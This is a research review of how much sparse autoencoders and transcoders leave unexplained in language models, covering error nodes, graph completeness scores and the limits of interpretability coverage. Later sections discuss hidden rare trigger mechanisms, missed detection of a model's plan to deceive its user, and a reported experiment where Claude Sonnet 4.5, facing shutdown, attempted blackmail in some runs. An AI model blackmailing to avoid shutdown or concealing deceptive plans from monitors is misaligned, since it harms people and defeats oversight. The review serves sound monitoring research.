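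These results show that curved concepts are split into fragments, but not that they end up in the residual. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with good reconstructions must preserve the geometry, even if no single latent reveals it. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance and did not examine what the unexplained part contained. Curvature could still enlarge the residual indirectly, because if a two-dimensional concept uses ten active latents, fewer are left for everything else on that token.

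Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE gives some evidence on this point. It replaces single directions with small groups of directions and limits the number of active groups instead of active latents. On Mistral-7B, the two groups that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for 67% of the activity among the groups selected for responding to month names. In an ordinary SAE, the top 12 latents accounted for 28% of the activity among the corresponding latents. The new SAEs also showed less absorption, in which a latent fails to activate where it should because a more specific one activates instead.

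In comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets, these improvements came with worse reconstruction. If the limit of one dimension per latent were the main cause of the residual, removing that limit should improve reconstruction. But the new design also changes the sparsity rule and penalises groups with many dimensions, and either change could have outweighed a gain from representing features as subspaces.

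## How much of a traced computation passes through the unexplained part?

Most of the measurements so far concern one layer at a time, but a language model's answer depends on steps in many layers. Researchers trace these steps with a circuit, a graph in which most nodes are latents and each edge shows how strongly one node affects a later one. Latents don't reconstruct the activations exactly, so part of the computation runs through the residuals they leave unexplained.

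### How errors grow from layer to layer

As in the test with SAEs at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, errors can compound when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once. Suppose each replacement adds an error of length ε, and each layer multiplies the length of any error it receives by at most g. The total error after layer n is then at most

eₙ = g × eₙ₋₁ + ε.

With ε = 0.1, the bound after 18 layers is 0.5 if g is 0.8, 1.8 if g is 1, and 12.8 if g is 1.2. Errors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the total error may be much smaller than the bound. But ε may grow from layer to layer as the dictionaries' inputs become more altered.

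In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on an 18-layer language model. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but read a feed-forward block's input and predict its output. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement model uses these predictions in place of every feed-forward block and keeps the original attention layers.

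With 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, the transcoder had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easily predicted tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million latents.

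### What an error node restores

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's error back to its prediction as a constant at every layer and token. The error is the difference between the feed-forward block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the original activations and output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a similar construction and notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors differ from one input to the next.

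Each of these constants becomes an error node in the graph. An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so a backward trace of the computation stops there.

Because the error node is a constant, it also stays the same when an investigator changes an earlier latent. Suppose a block outputs 10 on some prompt and the transcoder predicts 9, so the error node adds 1. If changing the latent would lower the block's real output to 4 and the transcoder's prediction to 6, the error node would still add 1, and the local replacement model would give 7 instead of 4.

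Ameisen and colleagues measured such discrepancies by making the same changes in both models. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded significantly over the following layers. As dictionaries grew, the direction of the effects became slightly less accurate and their size became considerably less accurate.

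### Circuits with error terms

An error node can also have inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. They write each activation as a = â + r, where â is the SAE's reconstruction and r is the error, and treat r as a node. Since r depends on the activation, edges can run into it as well as out of it, so an investigator can trace a path through the error to earlier latents without knowing what the error represents.

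They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The metric m compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. For each node, Marks and colleagues estimate how much m would change if the node took its value from a paired sentence with a plural subject:

effect ≈ (gradient of m at the node) × (value in the paired sentence − original value).

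In their experiments they average the gradient over ten points between the two values, which is more accurate in early layers. The circuit C consists of the nodes with the largest effects. To test it, they set every node outside C to its average value and measure

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node at its average. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for C, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. The formula has the same form as loss recovered and depends on its baseline in the same way. An earlier definition by Wang and colleagues, which *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics 1* reviews, needs no baseline, because it only requires the circuit's score to be close to the full model's.

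Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on held-out sentences, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But an error node holds a vector (512 numbers in Pythia-70M) and a neuron holds only one number, so Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing only the errors at attention and feed-forward outputs did less harm.

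As with the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, single-layer replacements raised the loss more in the residual stream (by 0.24 to 0.58 nats) than at an attention or feed-forward output (by 0.01 to 0.15 nats). The reported faithfulness values also exclude the first two layers, whose nodes tend to respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences, so they don't cover the whole path from the input to the verb.

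A circuit small enough for a person to read explains much less. For sentences like the one about the athlete, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, including some error nodes, and annotated them by hand. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. They also found that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and suggest that this share could measure SAE quality.

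### Completeness as what is left outside

Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for a different test from those above. They delete the circuit, keep everything else, and compute the faithfulness of what remains. The ideal value is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit should be able to do the task. For prediction recovered, variance explained and loss recovered, the ideal value is 1.

Deleting a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every SAE error still in place, whereas with neurons it took hundreds of deletions. In these tasks, the errors are therefore not sufficient to produce the right verb, although the model does much worse without them. They may carry some of the information about the subject, or later layers may work badly on activations that lack them.

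A score of 0 for the remainder doesn't prove that a circuit contains everything relevant. If the output is the XOR of two coin tosses and the circuit contains only one of them, the remainder scores 0, but the circuit's own faithfulness is also 0, which shows that something is missing. If two components are redundant, a circuit that contains only one has a faithfulness of 1, and only the remainder's score reveals the other, so an investigator needs both tests.

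A second experiment gives better evidence about what information the SAE errors contain. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They found a circuit of 67 latents, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and deleted those. On balanced data, the deletion reduced how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and raised its accuracy on the profession from 61.9% to 88.5%. The SAE errors were left in the model, so they can't have held much of the gender information the classifier was using.

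### Two scores for an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the vectors representing the prompt's words), the active latents, the error nodes and the output. With attention and normalisation held fixed, each node's contribution to a later latent is a single number, and these contributions add up to the latent's input before the activation threshold is applied.

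To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that the shares sum to 1. The influence of a node on the output is the product of the shares along a path, added up over all paths. If A is the matrix of shares, the matrix of influences is

B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where each power of A covers the paths with that number of edges.

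Two scores follow from these influences. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the token embeddings to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. For the completeness score, one takes the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes and averages it, weighting nodes by their influence on the output. Let I_v be the influence of node v, with a value of 1 for the output itself, and let E_v be the share of v's input that comes from error nodes. Then

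replacement = Σ I_t, summed over the token embeddings t,

completeness = Σ I_v (1 − E_v) / Σ I_v, summed over the latents and the output.

Here is a graph with one token, two latents and one error node.

| Node | Incoming edges | Shares | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 2 from the token | 100% | 0.65 |
| Latent 2 | 3 from latent 1, −1 from the error node | 75%, 25% | 0.60 |
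| Output | 6 from latent 2, 2 from latent 1, 2 from the error node | 60%, 20%, 20% | 1 |

Latent 1 has a direct influence of 0.20 and an influence of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 through latent 2, which makes 0.65. The token is its only input, so the token's influence, and the replacement score, is also 0.65. The error node has the remaining 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.35. Completeness is

(0.65 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.80) / (0.65 + 0.60 + 1) = 0.84.

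The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. It counts latent 2 as 75% explained, whereas the replacement score excludes every path that starts at the error.

A node's share of the influence can differ from the effect of deleting it. In this graph, the error node has 35% of the influence, but deleting it changes the output by only 10%, from 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 to 9 + 2 = 11. Deleting it removes its direct contribution of 2 but raises latent 2 from 2 to 3, which increases that latent's contribution from 6 to 9. These changes partly cancel because the error node's direct effect and its effect through latent 2 have opposite signs. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to using absolute values. In this example, that would raise the replacement score to 0.80 and completeness to 0.92.

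### Why shorter paths raise the replacement score

The two formulas are closely related. The total influence of the error nodes is Σ I_v E_v, and dividing it by Σ I_v gives 1 minus the completeness score. Therefore

1 − replacement = N × (1 − completeness),

where N = Σ I_v. N is also the average number of edges between the output and the token or error node where a path begins. In the example N is 2.25, and 2.25 × 0.156 = 0.35. The longer the paths, the more chances there are to run into an error node, so a small error share at each step can become a large share of the whole computation.

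Ameisen and colleagues published both scores for one prompt, which the model completes with "telephone". They compared the cross-layer transcoder with a per-layer transcoder, whose latents write only to their own layer.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | N implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.95 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 2.86 |

The error share at each step is almost the same. If the scores follow the definitions above, shorter paths account for most of the difference, since a completeness of 0.78 with an N of 1.95 would give a replacement score of 0.57. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues directly measured the length of paths from the tokens and found averages of 2.3 edges for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer one.

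Whether the shorter path is a better explanation depends on what the model does. Models often keep information available by amplifying it in successive layers, and a single cross-layer latent can represent all of that amplification. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents that the cross-layer graph reduced to latents in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If this reinforcement happens in the original model, some of the cross-layer transcoder's higher score comes from leaving out steps that the model takes.

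### What the scores leave out

Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding latents also improved them a lot, but with diminishing returns. An average can hide prompts on which tracing fails. For example, one request to Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware used scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because the transcoder had seen little text of this kind in training. The graph therefore could not show what had activated the latents involved in the refusal.

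Full graphs are too large to inspect, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes with little influence and count them as errors, which also makes the graph that people read less complete than the full one. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (their default setting) and 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives the same names to scores that count only the latents an investigator has put into labelled groups. Replacement scores from different papers may therefore refer to different sets of nodes.

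Neither score accounts for how the model chooses where to attend. A July 2025 note from Anthropic describes an attention head using two matrices, one for where the head attends and one for what information it reads and writes. Attribution graphs trace the information a head moves but take the attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with three options labelled A, B and C. The graph attributed the answer "B" mainly to latents that respond to text following "(b)", and didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph like this could get 1 on both scores. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made graphs "essentially useless", and chose case studies where attention mattered less.

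One response is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. The resulting model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. The transcoders for both models had replacement scores above 80%, so a reader could not have inferred this improvement from the scores alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces both the attention layers and the feed-forward blocks with sparse layers. The explanation then includes attention, but the attention replacements add their own reconstruction errors. Variance explained was above 0.6 in every layer, and in the middle of the network it was lower for the attention replacements than for the transcoders.

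### Attempts to reduce the share of error nodes

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports fairly high scores on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. The transcoders explain 70–80% of the variance. The 0.61 of Ameisen and colleagues came from different models and prompts, so the difference doesn't show how much the method has improved. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four designs more directly, using the same 100 prompts. Its design, which lets the number of active latents vary between layers, had the highest replacement and completeness scores.

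Allowing more active latents also reduces the error, but makes the graph larger. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for two image generators with the same sparsity penalty. In the part of each network that processes the image, the normalised error was 0.04–0.23 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.013–0.062 for SD3.5-medium. But the SD3.5 transcoders used 867 to 2,986 latents per token, compared with 137 to 584 for FLUX. The penalty had less effect on SD3.5 because its latents had smaller activations.

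Better graph scores do not guarantee that the latents can replace the model's feed-forward layers without error nodes. In an attribution graph, these nodes restore the original activations at every layer, so errors never compound. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore classes the replacement score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, and tests replacement separately by comparing the whole replacement model's predictions with the original's. It compares transcoders with several sparse versions of the model's own feed-forward neurons. The transcoders' FVU was between those of two neuron versions, but their KL divergence was substantially higher than that of any neuron version. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders were much better than neurons in reconstruction and interpretability, but their neuron baseline only set weakly active neurons to zero.

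Tracing through neurons can avoid reconstruction error. *ADAG* (2026) traces this way, and its attributions at each layer add up exactly to the output of its replacement model. The neuron circuits of Marks and colleagues have no error nodes either, but people find neurons harder to interpret than SAE latents. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave randomly chosen neurons an average interpretability of 32.6 and randomly chosen SAE latents 52.8. For the nodes with the largest effects on verb agreement, the averages were 30.2 for neurons and 62.3 for latents.

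## Does a high score justify saying that a model is understood?

Saying that a set of concepts explains a model may mean that the concepts describe how the model typically behaves, that they account for one particular output, such as a wrong diagnosis, or that they leave out nothing important. A high completeness score is good evidence about typical behaviour, but weak evidence about a particular output and hardly any evidence about whether something important is missing.

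*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Those other goals may require much less knowledge than predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs, which requires that nothing important is missing.

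### What each measure can support

Prediction recovered, variance explained and loss recovered are averages over many inputs, so they directly support claims about typical behaviour on the evaluation data.

The mean KL divergence also limits how often large errors can occur. Because the divergence is never negative, a mean of 0.1 nats implies that at most 2% of tokens can have a divergence of 5 nats or more. A larger share of such tokens would by itself push the mean above 0.1. To guarantee that no more than one token in a million has such a divergence, the mean would have to be at most 0.000005 nats. The loss increase gives no such guarantee, because decreases on some tokens can cancel increases on others.

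To explain one output, a researcher has to measure what the concepts leave out on that input. At the last layer, the residual's exact contribution to a class score is its inner product with the class weights. For a computation that spans many layers, the graph scores estimate how much influence comes from error nodes. Results for one input can be far from the average, as with the scrambled malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A nearly complete graph for one prompt is little evidence that the graph for the next prompt will be as complete.

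The claim that nothing important is missing covers every input and every mechanism, so a single counterexample refutes it. The best evidence for the claim comes from searching for one. One can delete the concepts and check whether the rest of the model still performs the task, as Marks and colleagues did, or test whether the dictionary contains concepts that the model is known to have. A failed search supports the claim only if the search would probably have found a missing mechanism if there were one.

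### A behaviour too rare to affect the average

Suppose a model has a mechanism that recognises an unusual code phrase and predicts the reply to it. The mechanism is active on one token in a million, and an SAE misses it entirely. With the SAE's reconstructions, the loss rises by 5 nats on those tokens, which means that the model gives the correct reply about 1/148 of its original probability. The mechanism has practically disappeared, but it adds only

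0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 nats

to the average loss. Even the smaller of the two loss increases that Delisle and Tan measured for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.065 nats, is 13,000 times as large. If deleting the activations raises the loss by 9 nats, the missing mechanism lowers loss recovered by 0.00006 percentage points. No reported score has enough decimal places to show this.

More decimal places wouldn't help much, because the evaluation is too small. McDougall and colleagues averaged over about 2.1 million tokens. The mechanism would be active on about two of them, with a 12% chance of being active on none if its occurrences are independent. Random variation would also hide the effect. If the loss increase has a standard deviation of 1 nat across tokens, its average over 2.1 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.0007 nats, which is 140 times the effect.

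Looking at the worst tokens instead of the average would help, since a rise of 5 nats is large, but only if the test set contains the code phrase. To have a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once, the test set needs about 3 million tokens if the mechanism is active on one token in a million, and about 3 billion if it is one in a billion. If the phrase never appears in the kind of text used for testing, adding more of that text won't help.

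Such a mechanism may still matter. At the same rate, a service that processes a billion tokens a day would activate it about 1,000 times a day, and anyone who knows the phrase could activate it at will. Olah's remark that rarity makes features less important is reasonable if importance means the effect on average performance, but it doesn't hold for a rare behaviour that does great harm.

### What the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed

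*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Each SAE used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many of the latents were easy to interpret, even though up to 35% of the variance remained unexplained. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues set this latent to ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence about what that latent does, but it isn't evidence about which concepts have no latent.

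To find missing concepts, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. This search found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could name tens of streets in many of them.

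Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents, meaning those that were ever active. The largest SAE had 12 million working latents, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents.

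The rule suggests that the largest SAE might well contain a latent for something as common as the code phrase in the example, and that the smallest would have roughly even odds of containing one. But the average loss would be practically the same with or without the latent. The rule also comes from ordinary nouns and depends on how often they appear in the SAE's training data, which included no conversations in the format Claude uses, so a behaviour common in conversations could be very rare in that data.

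A reconstruction may contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Reconstruction scores reflect such combinations, but a search for a single New York City latent would miss them. The 60% figure therefore measures how many boroughs have their own latent, and the SAE may preserve information about more of them.

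Larger dictionaries add missing concepts, but they also split existing ones across more latents. The smallest SAE had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so at least some of the additional latents represented new concepts.

Templeton and colleagues did not claim to have found all of the model's features, even at the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short". They expected that finding every feature at every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model itself.

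Later work, including the transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has not removed these concerns. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that reconstruction errors remain too high and that error nodes are an inadequate solution because they contain "everything else". They also cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that in GPT-2 small, SAEs trained on data for one task reduced the model's performance by 10%, compared with 40% for SAEs trained on the full range of text. An account of one task can therefore be much more complete than a general one, at least for that task.

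### Does a silent latent mean that the concept is absent?

Even if a dictionary has a latent for a concept, the latent may stay inactive when the concept is present. Researchers distinguish specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to measure, because one can look at the passages that activate the latent. To measure sensitivity, one first needs a way to find passages containing the concept that doesn't rely on the latent.

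In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 short passages. This yielded too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure anything. For the other three concepts, they found that the labels from *Scaling Monosemanticity* did not perfectly describe when the latents were active. Some evidence suggested that several latents together represent a broad topic, but they could not tell whether this fully explained the mismatch.

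Missing latents and low sensitivity both make silence less informative. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is planning to deceive its user, and the dictionary has a 60% chance of containing a latent for the relevant concept. If it does, the latent has a sensitivity of 90%. The dictionary then misses the plan 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46% of the time. If there are no false alarms, the probability of a deceptive plan after the dictionary shows nothing is

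(0.01 × 0.46) / (0.01 × 0.46 + 0.99) = 0.46%.

An inactive latent only halves the risk in this example. If the 60% and the 90% were both 99%, it would reduce the risk to 0.02%. An active latent would be convincing evidence of the concept in either case, because the example assumes no false alarms. A dictionary with large gaps can therefore be good at showing that a concept is present but poor at showing that it is absent.

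An SAE's training data can create such a gap. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations have them. Someone who looked for refusal using an SAE trained on general text might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

### A small share of the variance with large effects

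Even a mechanism that a model uses often can have little effect on variance explained. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, study a part of the activation, the J-space, that accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. They find it with the Jacobian lens, which gives a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. On average over 1,000 prompts, that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token now or later. The J-space consists of sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

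A model's J-space often contains words that appear in neither its prompt nor its output. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" in its J-space before it answers "8". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

One test of whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation used 90 prompts that each require an unstated intermediate step. The vector for each intermediate concept was the average activation over prompts that imply the concept, minus the average over all the intermediate concepts, so computing it did not require the lens. The J-space part typically explained 10–15% of this vector's variance. Swapping only that part for the corresponding part of another concept produced the matching new answer on 61% of the prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder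 did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the concept's J-space values were held fixed.

The difference was larger when the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. The J-space part was only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. However, they had rescaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6.5% of the squared length has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the J-space directions have a greater effect per unit of length, not how much each part contributes at its normal size. The lens also selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so we should expect them to have some advantage in naming things.

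Their deletion experiment avoids the rescaling problem. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-space directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The strongest version reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. It hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions, and most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less than answers to the multi-step questions. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic says that Claude "still interacted normally" without its J-space.

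A dictionary that reconstructed everything except these directions could therefore explain about 90% of the variance and increase the loss only modestly, yet be useless for studying multi-step reasoning. The result shows that a residual of that size could be this important, but not that any particular SAE's residual is, since a real SAE's residual may not contain these directions.

The other 90% or more of the variance also matters. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information needed for the continuation must therefore have come from outside the J-space.

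### How much coverage is enough?

Some argue that a partial account is enough for monitoring and debugging. Gurnee and colleagues believe that the Jacobian lens could be highly useful for monitoring because it takes one matrix multiplication per layer and produces words that a person can read. They tested it on a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

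They then removed the directions for words that mark the scenario as artificial. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, though in most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. The lens had found a concept that affected the model's behaviour, even though the J-space accounts for only a small share of the variance.

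Debugging can also succeed with an incomplete account of the model if the result is easy to check. For example, Marks and colleagues could reduce their classifier's reliance on gender without knowing what the SAE errors contained, because they could test it on balanced data. But this test supports only the claim that the classifier made little use of gender on biographies like those they tested.

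Safety claims that rely on the absence of a mechanism need much better coverage. Templeton and colleagues raise as a question for future research whether suppressing certain features could give high assurance that Claude will not provide helpful advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppression could give that assurance only if the model had no other way to produce the advice. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their results, and say that interpretability can't give confidence in a model's safety unless the analysis remains valid on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

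Some latents trained only on text also respond to images, and another latent responds both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. These examples are encouraging because they suggest that a latent may keep its meaning on new kinds of input, but they don't help with concepts that have no latent.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as the Spanish continuation did. The lens may also miss a plan whose main concept has no single-token name. They can still consistently support monitoring, because a monitor that catches only some harmful plans can be useful, even though it cannot guarantee that there are no others.

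If Olah is right that features below some level of rarity may be impossible to extract, listing features one by one may never achieve near-complete coverage. In the 2024 note from Anthropic, he suggests studying such features indirectly, as astronomers study matter they can't see. He also leaves open whether a far more efficient kind of dictionary learning could extract many of them. We can't yet use either approach to determine how many features remain.

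A third position is that usefulness is the test of understanding, which is consistent with the practical half of Sharkey and colleagues' definition. Their review combines the views of many researchers, so not every author necessarily accepts the definition. The advantage of this test is that tasks have measurable outcomes. Templeton and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that they have no clear ground truth to optimise, and that reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for interpretability.

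Sharkey and colleagues' examples show that a dictionary's usefulness can differ from its reconstruction quality. One group found a single latent that classified sentences as grammatically acceptable or not more accurately than the official labels of a standard dataset. But more often, no small set of latents captures the concept a task needs. The dictionary may be too small, its training data may be too narrow, or the model may not represent the concept in the way people expect. A completeness score can't distinguish these causes, and only the first is simply a lack of coverage.

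Usefulness is a good criterion for deciding whether to use a dictionary for a particular job, but it can't replace coverage as evidence that a mechanism is absent. A task score is also an average over test cases. If a monitor catches 99 of 100 known deceptive plans, that is good evidence that it will catch similar plans, but the test doesn't cover kinds of plans that nobody thought to include.
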